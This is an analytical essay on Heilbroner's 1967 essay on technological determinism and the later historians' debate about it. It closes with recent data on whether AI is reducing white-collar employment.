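# Heilbroner's "Do Machines Make History?" and Arguments over Whether Advanced AI Is Inevitable

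## Heilbroner's question and the claim that technology develops in a fixed order

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that this development shapes society. The idea tends to return whenever a new kind of machine spreads quickly. One current form is the belief that advanced AI will arrive whatever people decide. *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), an essay by Robert Heilbroner in *Technology and Culture*, is a standard attempt to work out how much of the theory is true. Heilbroner was an economist at the New School for Social Research and the author of *The Worldly Philosophers*, a popular history of economic thought. He expected to find some truth in the theory, but warned early on that he would also find "a great deal of missing evidence".

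Heilbroner wrote his paper when many Americans feared that automation would take their jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, activists and writers, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", their term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They expected it to yield almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. They estimated that over eight million Americans wanted work and had none, twice the official figure, and asked for an adequate income for every family as a matter of right. Heilbroner signed the statement, though not the covering letter to the president. According to the magazine Modern Age, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within about a year. The signers wanted government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of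 cybernation, but they mostly assumed it would arrive and argued about what the country should do next.

### Marx's mills and two questions

Heilbroner took his text from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*. "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord," Marx wrote there, and "the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist." Machines affect history in other ways too: weapons change politics, radio and television change attitudes, and tools change the texture of daily life. Heilbroner put all of that aside. He wanted to know whether technology determines the social and economic order, so that medieval technology brought about feudalism, say, or industrial technology is the necessary and sufficient condition for capitalism. He split the problem in two:

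1. If the mills really do give us feudalism and capitalism, then technical change is the prime mover of social history. What explains technical change itself? Why does technology evolve in the sequence it does?
2. What does "gives you" mean? By what steps does a way of producing things affect the social relations around it?

Heilbroner argued that productive technologies appear in a roughly fixed order (the sequence claim) and that a given technology imposes a certain pattern on work and its supervision (the shaping claim). A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

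Heilbroner first stated very strongly the claim that technology develops in a fixed order. The steam-mill follows the hand-mill, he wrote, because the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He held that no society can reach the steam-mill without passing through the age of the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant without mastering steam, or nuclear power without living through the age of electricity. He knew of no empirical studies on the question but offered three pieces of evidence that he called suggestive.

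### Three pieces of evidence

Heilbroner began with simultaneous invention, in which several people independently discover or invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray on February 14, 1876, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent bulbs in 1880, according to a passage by Brian Potter reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. So many coincidences would be very strange if inventors drew their ideas at random, and Heilbroner concluded that they work along a "well-defined frontier of knowledge".

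For this phenomenon, he relied on a 1961 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton, who called such cases multiples. Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person ever made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This is hard to refute, since anyone can claim that someone else would eventually have made a lone discovery. Merton was more careful in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn to the same problem. Social needs, developments within the science, or both may draw them to it. Two people who make the same invention at about the same time may therefore have had the same knowledge and responded to the same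 demand, which would not show that technology has only one possible path.

The chance of solving a problem can depend heavily on how many teams work on it. Suppose each team has a one in ten chance of solving it within a decade, independently of the others. With *n* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 88 percent for twenty teams and 19 percent for two. The chance that at least two succeed, producing a recorded multiple, is about 61 percent with twenty teams and 1 percent with two. A list of multiples will therefore consist disproportionately of problems that many people worked on, and it isn't evidence of what would have happened to a problem that few people cared about. Merton recognized this, pointing out that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others tried and failed, and that if funders cut the number of people on a problem, its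 solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Matt Clancy raises a related worry in *How common is independent discovery?* The compilers of these lists never surveyed ideas in general, so the lists prove that independent discovery is possible but don't show how common it is.

Heilbroner also pointed to clusters of inventions. In a footnote he quotes S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting and 20 or 30 ways of controlling births. Gilfillan asked how inventions could arrive in groups that serve the same function if each were without a cause. Shared demand explains this quite well, since a great many people wanted to fly. And 21 ways of flying suggest that technology branches into many paths rather than following a single one.

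Heilbroner's next piece of evidence is the absence of leaps. Most advances look incremental, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. But he added that advances look this way "particularly in retrospect", which weakens the evidence. A historian who works backwards from a finished machine picks out its ancestors and leaves out the dead ends, so the remaining steps look small and well directed. Even if the steps really are small, there could be more than one path. Heilbroner compared technology with nature, which also makes no sudden leaps, but biological evolution branches constantly even though it is gradual. The lack of electrical experiments in 1500 supports a weaker claim, that inventions have prerequisites.

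Heilbroner also cited predictability as evidence that technology develops in a fixed order. He suggested that many scientists would be willing to predict the general nature of technological capability 25 or even 50 years ahead. Their willingness doesn't show that they would be right, and he knew that past forecasts had a poor record. He referred readers to the "chastening mistakes" catalogued by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman in *The Sources of Invention*, but argued that modern forecasters predict likely avenues of scientific advance, or functions that technology will perform, rather than specific machines. Even a correct forecast of that kind would be weak evidence for a fixed order, because engineers can often predict a capability simply by knowing that someone intends to pay for it.

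This evidence is also in some tension with his evidence from simultaneous invention. Ogburn and Thomas concluded from their 148 cases that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but cannot be known in advance. If they were right, frequent simultaneous invention is no reason to expect good forecasts.

The 1964 memorandum warned that private industry might create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, but by 1966 American unemployment had fallen below 4 percent. This mistaken forecast was about employment, however, and Heilbroner claimed only that technical capability was predictable.

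### Knowledge, workmanship and the steam engine

Heilbroner thought he could strengthen the case by explaining why technology should develop in a fixed order. He named two constraints: the stock of knowledge and what he called the material competence of an age.

The constraint of knowledge is that people can hardly build what nobody knows how to build. In Heilbroner's account, one scientific barrier after another gave way from the middle of the nineteenth century, and the electrical, chemical, aeronautical, electronic, nuclear and space stages of technology followed. The search for a way to find longitude at sea fits this account. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that seventeenth-century England had pressing practical reasons to want a method, but a Newtonian treatment of the moon's motion had to wait for the theory in Newton's *Principia*, and the accuracy of astronomical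 measurements limited it even then.

Heilbroner saw that this raises the further question of whether knowledge itself has to grow in a fixed order. He called this "a very uncertain question" but tentatively answered yes, at least in broad outline, because science had developed along roughly parallel lines in classical Greece, China, the high Arabian culture and the West since the Renaissance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Arab scholars worked from Greek texts and Europeans later worked from both Greek and Arabic ones, so these are not four independent cases.

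His account of material competence is better, and the steam engine is his main example. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine called the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from bent pipes. It did no useful work, and Heilbroner treats it as an expensive toy. An engine that delivers power economically requires both some knowledge of the elastic properties of steam and large iron cylinders accurate enough for a piston to slide inside without letting steam past. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting that fit. A better boring machine from the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who had worked on boring cannon, solved the problem. The steam engine therefore depended on a toolmaking trade that had developed partly to serve the army and navy.

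Heilbroner argued that a new machine can become a working technology only when many industries are able to supply what it needs. He called this requirement technological congruence, a term he took from Richard LaPiere's *Social Change*. One good cylinder, for example, is only a single machine until foundries, toolmakers and other trades adapt what they produce. Industries can do that only if they have already specialised, and specialisation depends on how much capital a society has built up. Because capital accumulates slowly, Heilbroner counted it as an "independent regulator" of how far technique can reach. He gave Charles Babbage's calculator as his example of a machine "born too soon".

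This seems to be the strongest part of the essay. It explains the delay of some seventeen centuries between Hero and Watt without assuming that anyone lacked genius. It also allows for social causes indirectly, because how fast a society accumulates capital depends on its laws, markets and politics as well as its tools. Babbage's case probably belongs here too. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working calculating engine to one of his designs, using a level of precision that engineers of his day could have reached. Problems with money and management may have hindered him at least as much as the limits of metalworking.

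### What prerequisites leave open

Even if inventions have prerequisites, they need not develop in a single fixed order. Suppose invention C needs both A and B, but neither A nor B needs the other. Of the six possible orders, the prerequisites allow two, A, B, C and B, A, C, so either A or B can come first. Mathematicians call this a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs and leaves other pairs free. For Heilbroner's single avenue, every stage would have to need the one just before it.

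The prerequisites also don't determine whether C ever appears. History can stop after A, after B, after both, or before either. That makes seven possible histories that respect the prerequisites, and C appears in two of them. The count doesn't measure how likely each history is. For the steam engine, A might be a working knowledge of steam and B the accurate boring of large cylinders. Hero's world had a little of A and none of B. Sometimes A and B both exist and C still doesn't appear. The scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, the microwave device that came before the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whose work Potter discusses in another passage on (Roughly) Daily. Potter suspects that such delays are common.

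One step in Heilbroner's sequence, from steam power to the hydroelectric plant, is doubtful. A hydroelectric plant uses falling water, not steam, to turn a turbine that drives a generator, and Europeans had been grinding grain with water wheels for centuries before Watt. Steam power is a closer technical ancestor of the nuclear power station, which typically uses reactor heat to boil water and drives its turbines with the steam.

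A defender could reply that the age of steam supplied the cheap iron, machine tools, railways and capital, and that nobody would have built large dams and generators without them. This is plausible, and it repeats the congruence argument, but it uses "steam-mill" to mean the general level of an industrial economy rather than a machine. Heilbroner does use the word that way elsewhere in the essay, for "the technology of the nineteenth century". On that reading, the claim that the steam-mill comes before the hydroelectric plant amounts to little more than saying that the nineteenth century came before the twentieth. A more interesting claim would be that no other route, such as water power and good machine tools, could have led to the same result, but he gives no evidence for that.

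Clancy considers such routes in *Are technologies inevitable*. He first argues for strong path dependence, in which early accidents can send later development in very different directions. Inventions seem to be largely combinations of existing pieces, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. But he then argues that the useful combinations may be few, and that people can probably find the same regularities of nature by many paths. If that is right, the technologies people eventually develop are more predictable than the order in which they develop them, which is nearly the opposite of technology advancing along a single avenue.

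### Heilbroner's own limits

Heilbroner claimed less than his boldest sentences suggest. He wrote that his evidence was not proof and could at best support "a prima facie case of plausibility". He admitted that people who reason about technical sequences easily assume that whatever came earlier must have caused what came later. Four pages after writing of "one and only one grand avenue", he claimed only a "roughly ordered progression" of productive technology, an idea logical enough to deserve empirical study. This weaker claim is the one to judge him by, since his evidence supports nothing stronger.

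Heilbroner also limited his claim of a fixed sequence to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology", and he said that very little was known about what encourages or discourages that interest. The claim is therefore conditional. If people build a certain machine, they will build it after the things it depends on. Evidence for this order does not establish that a technology is inevitable, meaning that it will arrive whatever people decide.

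One of Heilbroner's own cases shows the difference. French makers introduced a system of interchangeable parts, and English makers later did so independently. By the logic of simultaneous invention, the system was due. But it did not catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions to hinder it.

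## The claim that technology shapes society, and why Heilbroner called it soft determinism

Heilbroner argued that technology shapes society because each machine a society adopts takes a particular kind of workforce and supervision to run. He limited this claim to relationships "directly connected with the process of production itself".

### Workers and supervisors

Heilbroner used the hand-mill to stand for late medieval technology. That technology needed skilled or semiskilled craftsmen, who could work at home or in a small workshop and whose hours varied a good deal with the season. The steam-mill needed semiskilled or unskilled operatives, who could work only at the factory and only while the machinery was running. This was partly because one steam engine drove many machines through shafts and belts, so the people tending them had to be in the same building at the same time. Heilbroner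 thought that electronic technology was raising the proportion of skilled workers again. He expected automation to change the mix of skills and the place of work, and thought it might drastically reduce the labour time needed for production.

Supervision changed as well. In an eighteenth-century handicraft shop, a master dealt with his own men, while in a nineteenth-century factory, a manager confronted a whole body of workers. The semi-automated plant of the 1960s, where materials flowed continuously, had yet another structure because its intricate production needed more elaborate internal controls. Heilbroner said little about what those controls were, so his contrast between the workshop and the factory is much clearer than the one between the factory and the automated plant.

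Hand tools seem to leave the organisation of work fairly open. In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) describes textile artisans who owned their spinning wheels and looms until poverty left them working on a merchant's equipment, often at home. In the eighteenth century, some British textile employers gathered workers into central workshops, with some extra division of labour but no change in technique. An independent artisan, a home worker and a closely watched employee could therefore all use the same kind of wheel. Steam power allowed fewer arrangements. A technology seems to rule out some ways of organising work rather than select a single one. MacKenzie cites the critic Raymond Williams's point that "to determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel, and the claim that technology shapes society is easier to defend if it is about limits.

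### The manager and the capitalist

Heilbroner tested Marx's claim that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist against the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist but had a technical base like that of old-fashioned capitalism. Soviet factories had managers but no private owners. He concluded that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist".

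This comparison is useful because the machines stay roughly constant while ownership varies. But Soviet planners imported American factory designs and management methods in the 1920s and 1930s, so some of the similarity may come from copying rather than from the machines. Heilbroner also suspected that similar technologies were producing similar social troubles in Russia and America, such as anomie, a loss of shared norms, but he admitted the evidence was superficial.

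In *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, the philosopher William Shaw (1979) distinguishes work relations from ownership relations. Work relations are the technical arrangements that production needs, such as who does which task. Ownership relations determine who controls the equipment and the product. In these terms, Heilbroner thought that the steam-mill largely fixes work relations but leaves ownership open.

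Shaw draws the distinction to defend a bolder view, which he attributes to Marx. On his reading, Marx's "productive forces" include human skill and knowledge as well as tools and raw materials, and the hand-mill stands for the general level of technology and skill in its time. As these forces grow, existing ownership relations may prevent people from using them. People are too rational to give up the gains, so they eventually change those relations. Shaw gives Marx's example of ancient Rome, which had accumulated wealth, well-developed trade, and workers who owned no means of production, but didn't become capitalist because its productive forces were not advanced enough. He concedes that "productive-force determinism" would be a more exact name for the theory than technological determinism.

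MacKenzie thinks this gets Marx wrong. A strong technological determinist has to believe both that technical change causes social change and that technical change has no social causes. MacKenzie finds something close to the opposite in the long discussion of machinery in *Capital*. There, capitalism begins with a new class of wage workers using the old tools. Employers then bring them together and divide up their tasks, but skilled hand workers can still resist. Machinery comes last, and employers adopt it partly to break that resistance. MacKenzie adds that if the productive forces include human labour power, then conscious human choice helps drive history. Even the aphorism about the mills may be historically wrong. The medievalist Marc Bloch found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract dues more easily from centralised water mills.

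Shaw answered the point about timing by arguing that capitalism could come before the factory, as long as it arose in response to the productive forces of its own day. This makes Marx consistent but the theory difficult to test, since a historian would need to measure the level of productive forces separately from the social arrangements they are supposed to explain. Shaw seems to be right about Marx's general statements, and MacKenzie about Marx's detailed history of machinery. Their disagreement matters little for Heilbroner's purposes, because technology could shape society whether or not Marx believed it did.

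### Typewriters, spinning mules and machine tools

Heilbroner warned against crediting visible machinery with changes that have other causes. He quoted Gilfillan, who complained that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, and the typewriter and typesetting machine with making great modern newspapers possible. Japan had both women office workers and great newspapers with practically no help from either machine, so the machines were not necessary for these changes, though they may have sped them up in America.

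Heilbroner also noted that designers have to take account of how educated workers are and what they cost, so a machine will "reflect, as much as mould, the social relationships of work". He gave no examples of this, but MacKenzie collects several:

- **The self-acting mule.** In 1835 Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, called this automatic spinning machine "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes". In Lancashire it did nothing of the kind. According to research by William Lazonick, the adult men who ran the mules kept their jobs, built a strong union and won standard wage lists. Employers found it useful to have these men in charge of the assistants who joined broken threads, and they even chose mules that were slightly less automatic than they could have been.
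- **Typesetting.** British employers wanted a machine that would undercut well-paid hand compositors. The Hattersley typesetter split the job into parts, while the Linotype kept it whole. The London compositors' union preferred the Linotype because it did not depend on "boy or girl labour", and that was the machine that prevailed.
- **Automatic machine tools.** The historian David Noble found that engineers had two ways to automate metal cutting. Record-playback left control with the machinist, while numerical control moved it to management. Noble suggests that this was why numerical control won, although firms still needed experienced machinists to prevent ruined parts and expensive crashes.

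MacKenzie cautions that historians often have better evidence of what employers hoped for than of what happened, and that there were still too few detailed studies to generalise from. Even so, these cases are a problem for Heilbroner. As he said, each machine requires certain skills and makes some kinds of supervision easier than others. But if engineers can choose between two machines that do the same job and distribute control differently, we cannot tell how people will organise the work from the general level of technology alone. Heilbroner needed to draw conclusions from that general level, because he wanted to say something about society fifty years ahead without knowing which machines it would use.

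### What James meant by soft determinism

Heilbroner concluded that we should practise what William James had called "soft determinism", but James meant something rather different by it, a position on free will. He coined "hard determinism" and "soft determinism" in an 1884 address to Harvard divinity students, according to Bob Doyle's website The Information Philosopher. Hard determinists hold that earlier causes fix everything people do, so free will doesn't exist. Soft determinists agree about the causes but say that people are free anyway. Philosophers now call this position compatibilism, and Doyle traces it to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. In *The dilemma of determinism*, James dismissed it as "a quagmire of evasion" because he thought its use of the pleasant word "freedom" obscured the real question of fact.

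James's soft determinist is thus a complete determinist who still uses the word "freedom". Heilbroner's soft determinist believes only that technology is one powerful influence on society among several, and that society also influences technology. By James's standards this is hardly determinism. James coined the label as a criticism, but Heilbroner used it to recommend his own view.

Almost everyone agrees that technology has some influence on society, so soft determinism in its looser sense is not very informative until its defenders specify how much influence technology has and over what. Heilbroner made a start on this. He wrote that if we knew the technical core of a society fifty years ahead, we could derive a profile of the labour skills and supervision it would need, but we might get only a hint of its sociological character and perhaps nothing about its politics.

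He then set out three qualifications that he had put off earlier in the essay:

1. Invention is itself a social activity, and some societies do far more of it than others. Classical China, for example, developed great technical skill in some fields but neglected it in production.
2. The direction of invention responds to incentives. Rewards and public policy help to decide whether technology advances in war, the arts, agriculture or industry.
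3. A new technology has to fit existing institutions. Labour-saving machines have little appeal where labour is cheap and plentiful, and mass production is of little use without a mass market. Slavery, Heilbroner noted, seems generally to have discouraged the use of machinery.

Heilbroner used interchangeable parts as his example of incentives, but their success in America illustrates equally well that a technology must fit a society's institutions, since it owed something to high wages and the absence of guilds as well as to government support. MacKenzie cites Merritt Roe Smith's history of the armoury at Harpers Ferry, where highly skilled gunmakers opposed mechanised production, often bitterly and occasionally with violence. American workers could evidently resist without guilds, which suggests that government support mattered a great deal.

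Heilbroner admitted that it was tempting, given these qualifications, to discard technological determinism altogether. He preferred to demote technology from the prime mover of history to a "mediating factor" that both acts on society and is acted on by it. This is reasonable for the claim that technology shapes society, because the qualifications are about which machines people invent and adopt. A society that builds a steam-mill for social reasons will still need people to tend it.

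### High capitalism and low socialism

Heilbroner gave a historical explanation for why technology so often feels like an outside force, even though society has this much influence over it. He argued that before the market system, no institution had been able to direct inventive talent systematically towards production. Capitalism did, and he reversed Marx's aphorism to make the point, saying that the "rising inventor-manufacturer" also gave us the steam-mill. MacKenzie finds a similar view in Marx's *Capital*.

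Markets also spread new machines without anyone deciding to spread them. A mill owner who installs a cheaper process puts pressure on competitors to do the same, and the weavers who lose their work can't point to a person who chose that outcome. The prevailing belief in laissez-faire discouraged governments from softening the effects. From the middle of the nineteenth century, organised science further stimulated technical change. To the people living through it, this change therefore seemed to come from nowhere and to happen regardless of what they wanted.

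Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem specific to the period of "high capitalism and low socialism", when people have unleashed technical change but still have only rudimentary means of controlling it. He included socialism because a planned economy devoted to maximising output or minimising costs would adopt new techniques as readily as a capitalist one.

This historical limit applies to technology's force over society, not to the sequence claim, which Heilbroner made about any society interested in developing productive technology. Brian Martin, who worked in science and technology studies at the University of Wollongong, blurs the two claims in his review of the 1994 collection that reprinted the essay. He describes Heilbroner as arguing that technology develops in a single direction "under capitalism, and only capitalism", because of the autonomous operation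 of the market. But Heilbroner explained the order of inventions by knowledge and material competence, and his examples included the medieval hand-mill. He used the market to explain why machines spread so fast and were so hard to resist. If he was right, a society could gain much more control over how it uses technology without being able to change the order in which inventions become possible.

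Heilbroner ended by saying that the problem would remain relevant until public control over technology was "far greater than anything that now exists". He expected society to move that way because he thought that the free play of market forces was declining and that technical change would bring pressure for more organisation and deliberate control. His forecast about market forces was poor. From the late 1970s many Western governments deregulated industries and sold off state companies, and the Soviet system collapsed in 1991.

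### The technician and the bureaucrat

In his best-known forecast, about work, Heilbroner did not know whether computers would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but thought it "beyond question" that they would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. The forecast held up well for several decades. Office work expanded along with computing, and by one recent count the United States still has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs.

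That number has been falling lately. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers found 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies not hiring workers rather than laying them off. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic.

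These causes are hard to separate because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the same year that American interest rates began to rise steeply. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, compares industries within states by their exposure to AI, which helps to rule out causes that affect the whole economy equally. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is less able to rule out the pandemic boom, since the industries most exposed to AI may also have been the ones that hired too many people.

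The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) points out that the main office sectors have shed jobs while their output has kept growing. Heilbroner had allowed for something like this when he wrote that automation might drastically reduce the need for labour time. If AI turns out to explain much of the shortfall in jobs, that would be evidence for the claim that technology shapes society, because a new technology would again have changed the workforce that production requires. But it would count against his confidence that the computer age would keep needing large numbers of technicians and bureaucrats.

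## The 1994 debate among historians and a later defence of determinism

By the early 1990s, according to Martin, hardly any historians of technology still believed in technological determinism, although much of the public took it for granted. A 1989 workshop on the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led to *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. It contains thirteen essays by twelve authors. Two are by Heilbroner: a reprint of his 1967 article and a new chapter, "Technological Determinism Revisited".

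Smith and Marx, as quoted by the sociologist David Hess, define technological determinism as the belief that an invention takes on "a life of its own" once a society has adopted it. They range its versions from hard to soft. Hard determinists think technology has the power to change society and leaves people little or no choice. Soft determinists treat the history of technology as a history of human actions, and place each machine among the economic, political and cultural forces around it. The editors' definition starts when an invention enters society, so it covers only the claim that technology shapes society. Someone could accept it and still believe that inventions might appear in almost any order.

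Martin reports that Heilbroner backtracks in his new chapter towards a soft determinism, in which technology and society influence each other. "Backtracks" seems too strong, since Heilbroner had already recommended soft determinism by name in 1967. Martin adds that mutual influence seems to be the standard position in the book. The contributors differ more over what to study. Heilbroner cared about broad historical trends, while most of the others wanted to show how varied and accidental technical change looks in particular cases.

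### Bimber's three meanings

The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought that people who argue about determinism often mean different things by it. He distinguished three meanings:

- **Normative.** People have let standards such as efficiency and productivity become independent of their political and ethical values.
- **Nomological** (from the Greek word for law). Technology causes social practices in a law-like way.
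- **Unintended consequences.** Nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology, so societies end up in situations that no one chose.

Bimber argued that only the nomological meaning is both technological and deterministic. On the normative account, the cause is people's attitudes, which they could give up. Unintended consequences show that people are bad at prediction, but not that machines fix the outcome, and laws and wars have unintended consequences too.

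He also wanted to restrict "technology" to physical objects. If the word covers whole ways of organising production, the supposed cause already includes part of society. A historian who counts the factory system as a technology, for example, can't then claim to have discovered that technology produced foremen, because foremen are part of the factory system.

According to *“Does Technology Drive History?”: A Brief Review*, on the blog The Frailest Thing, Heilbroner's 1967 essay is representative of the nomological view. Bimber used Karl Marx as his test case and concluded that any theory of history strict enough to count as technological determinism would be implausible. But by Bimber's standard, Heilbroner was probably not a technological determinist. In his account, technology depends on skills, supplier industries and accumulated capital as well as machines. He also accepted that incentives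 steer invention, and he doubted that we could learn much about politics from technology.

Bimber wanted historians to stop using the language of determinism for the social effects of technology. This would make their vocabulary more precise, but it wouldn't tell anyone how large those effects are. Few causes in social life are law-like. Higher cigarette taxes don't make every smoker quit, but governments still want to know how many will. Likewise, it is worth knowing whether a particular machine usually leads to a certain kind of supervision.

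### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that how much a technological system shapes society depends on the system's age. He sought a position between determinism and social constructivism, the view that social groups, interests and circumstances shape which technologies people make and how they use them. He thought constructivism best explains young systems and determinism best explains mature ones. He called what a system gains as it matures "technological momentum".

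The railway shows how this can happen. Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, lists what an American railway needed besides locomotives: tracks, bridges, stations and signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, specially trained engineers and telegraphers, and rules that standardised track gauges and time zones. At first, a company can choose almost any gauge at little cost. Once it has laid thousands of miles of track, changing the gauge means moving the rails and altering the rolling stock. By then, investors, employees and whole towns also depend on the railway as it is.

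Large systems also tend to absorb their surroundings. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of big companies that buy their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Sometimes the reason to expand is purely technical. Suppose a factory district needs 100 megawatts of electricity by day and 20 in the evening, and a residential district needs 30 by day and 90 in the evening. Two separate power companies would need 100 + 90 = 190 megawatts of capacity between them. A single company serving both districts would need only 130, the combined demand by day. Each such merger saves money and leaves fewer independent companies that might have done things differently.

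Momentum makes change difficult, but not impossible. In 1886 railway companies in the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days, so that their trains could run on northern lines. Because they were conforming to a larger system, the change also shows how strong momentum can be. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that after Hughes's phases of growth and momentum, mature systems may be reconfigured, face political challenges or go into decline. American passenger railways declined steeply in the twentieth century as travellers turned to cars and aeroplanes.

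The idea becomes circular if a historian calls a system mature because it resisted change, then uses its maturity to explain the resistance. It is more useful when the historian measures maturity separately, for example by the capital invested or the number of people employed. Used that way, it gives qualified support to the shaping claim and has no bearing on the sequence claim.

### The word "technology"

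Leo Marx thought that the word "technology" itself encourages determinist thinking. When it entered English in the seventeenth century, it meant a branch of learning about the practical arts. The social theorist Thorstein Veblen and a few other American writers gave the word its modern sense around 1900, but it became popular only in the 1930s. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had no entry for it. Earlier, people spoke of machinery, inventions or "the mechanic arts", a phrase that called to mind men with dirty hands at workbenches.

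The newer word, "technology", is more abstract and can cover a locomotive, the company that runs it, the workforce and the regulations all at once, but people who use it usually picture only the hardware. They then find it natural to say that technology transformed America, although investors, legislators and engineers did much of the transforming. Marx called the concept hazardous because it lets us treat the practical arts as "a virtually autonomous, all-encompassing agent of change".

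His own evidence suggests that the word did little to create the belief. The essayist Thomas Carlyle announced an "Age of Machinery" in 1829, and Karl Marx published his line about the two mills in 1847. Neither needed the modern word to think that machines were remaking society. Others in the collection trace the belief to a faith in progress. Smith and the historian Michael L. Smith find it in popular American prints of railways and telegraph lines crossing the continent. Rosalind Williams finds it in Turgot and Condorcet, French Enlightenment writers who expected civilisation to advance in step with science and technology. "Not machines but people create technological determinism," she concludes, and she urges readers to ask whose interests the belief serves. That is a good question to ask anyone selling a machine, but the answer doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

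### Carts, printing blocks and ploughs

The book's strongest evidence against determinism comes from two chapters about societies before industrialisation. They also help correct the book's emphasis on American history, which five of the seven chapters with substantial case studies draw on.

Richard Bulliet, a historian of the Middle East, examined block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport in Islamic countries. He found that social barriers kept all three out of mainstream use. For example, surviving paper amulets show that craftsmen in medieval Egypt printed Arabic text from blocks centuries before Gutenberg, but scholars and officials continued to use copyists.

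Wheeled transport is a stranger case, because people in the region had it and largely gave it up. Some of the world's earliest evidence for wheeled vehicles comes from Mesopotamia around 3000 BC, but few were in use by the time Arab armies arrived in the seventh century AD, according to the encyclopedia article *Land Transportation*. The evidence for this decline is mostly that medieval Islamic writers hardly ever mention such vehicles. The decline began before Islam, so religion can't have started it. In an earlier book, *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), Bulliet had argued that it happened because pack camels carried goods more cheaply than ox-carts.

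The abandonment of carts counts against the strong form of the sequence claim, because a society travelling along "one and only one grand avenue of advance" should not give up the wheel. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that inventions have prerequisites. Printing shows that a technique can be available for centuries without becoming important, which counts against the view that people will widely build whatever they can. Heilbroner had conceded in 1967 that a technology must fit existing institutions. Bulliet's cases do little to weaken the shaping claim, because Heilbroner made it about technologies that a society actually uses.

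Peter Perdue, a historian of China, challenged the shaping claim more directly. He compared Chinese agriculture with farming in medieval Western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia, looking for a single driving force, and found that technology, population and class structure each failed as a general explanation. He proposed an "equilibrium" model in which several factors reinforce one another. In a hypothetical village, for example, a heavy plough needs a large team of oxen, so it is worth using if peasants pool their animals. Pooling is easier if they farm common fields, and the extra grain feeds more people, who can clear more land for the plough. A historian could start with any of these factors and make it look like the cause.

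If Perdue is right, technology isn't the prime mover of agrarian history, and nobody can infer a society's structure from its tools alone. Marx's aphorism about the hand-mill, taken literally, would then be false. The objection is weaker against Heilbroner, who had already reduced technology to a mediating factor and thought its force was peculiar to the age of "high capitalism and low socialism". All three of Perdue's societies fall outside that age. But Heilbroner also hoped to infer a future society's workforce from its technical core, and Perdue's argument would make that harder, because the same tools could belong to more than one stable arrangement.

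### Broad histories and close ones

Thomas Misa, another contributor, had surveyed ten years of writing about technology in 1988 and found no consensus on determinism. Philosophers were the most enthusiastic about it. Business historians argued that technology had shaped the modern firm, while labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or rejected the machines that managers brought in. Misa thought that a study's conclusion depended more on its scale than on its discipline. Scholars writing broad histories gave machines a causal role, while those writing close studies did not. In the 1994 collection he recommended studying a middle level, the institutions between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state.

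This pattern could mean that determinism is a mistake that comes from studying history too broadly. A historian who covers three centuries can't follow every argument in every boardroom, and so may attribute people's decisions to machines. But the pattern could also mean that close study misleads. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Someone who investigated each fire would find a different accident every time and might conclude that there was no regularity.

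The insurer's method works because most house fires are independent of one another, but choices about technology often aren't. A government can ban a machine for everybody at once, and firms copy each other's mistakes, so studying more people over more years doesn't guarantee that their choices will cancel out. A determinist has to explain what pushes so many different decisions towards the same result. The philosopher Philip Brey (2003) thought it was difficult to connect close studies of technology with theories of modern society as a whole. Misa (2009), in *Findings follow framings*, was still calling for strategies to move between these levels.

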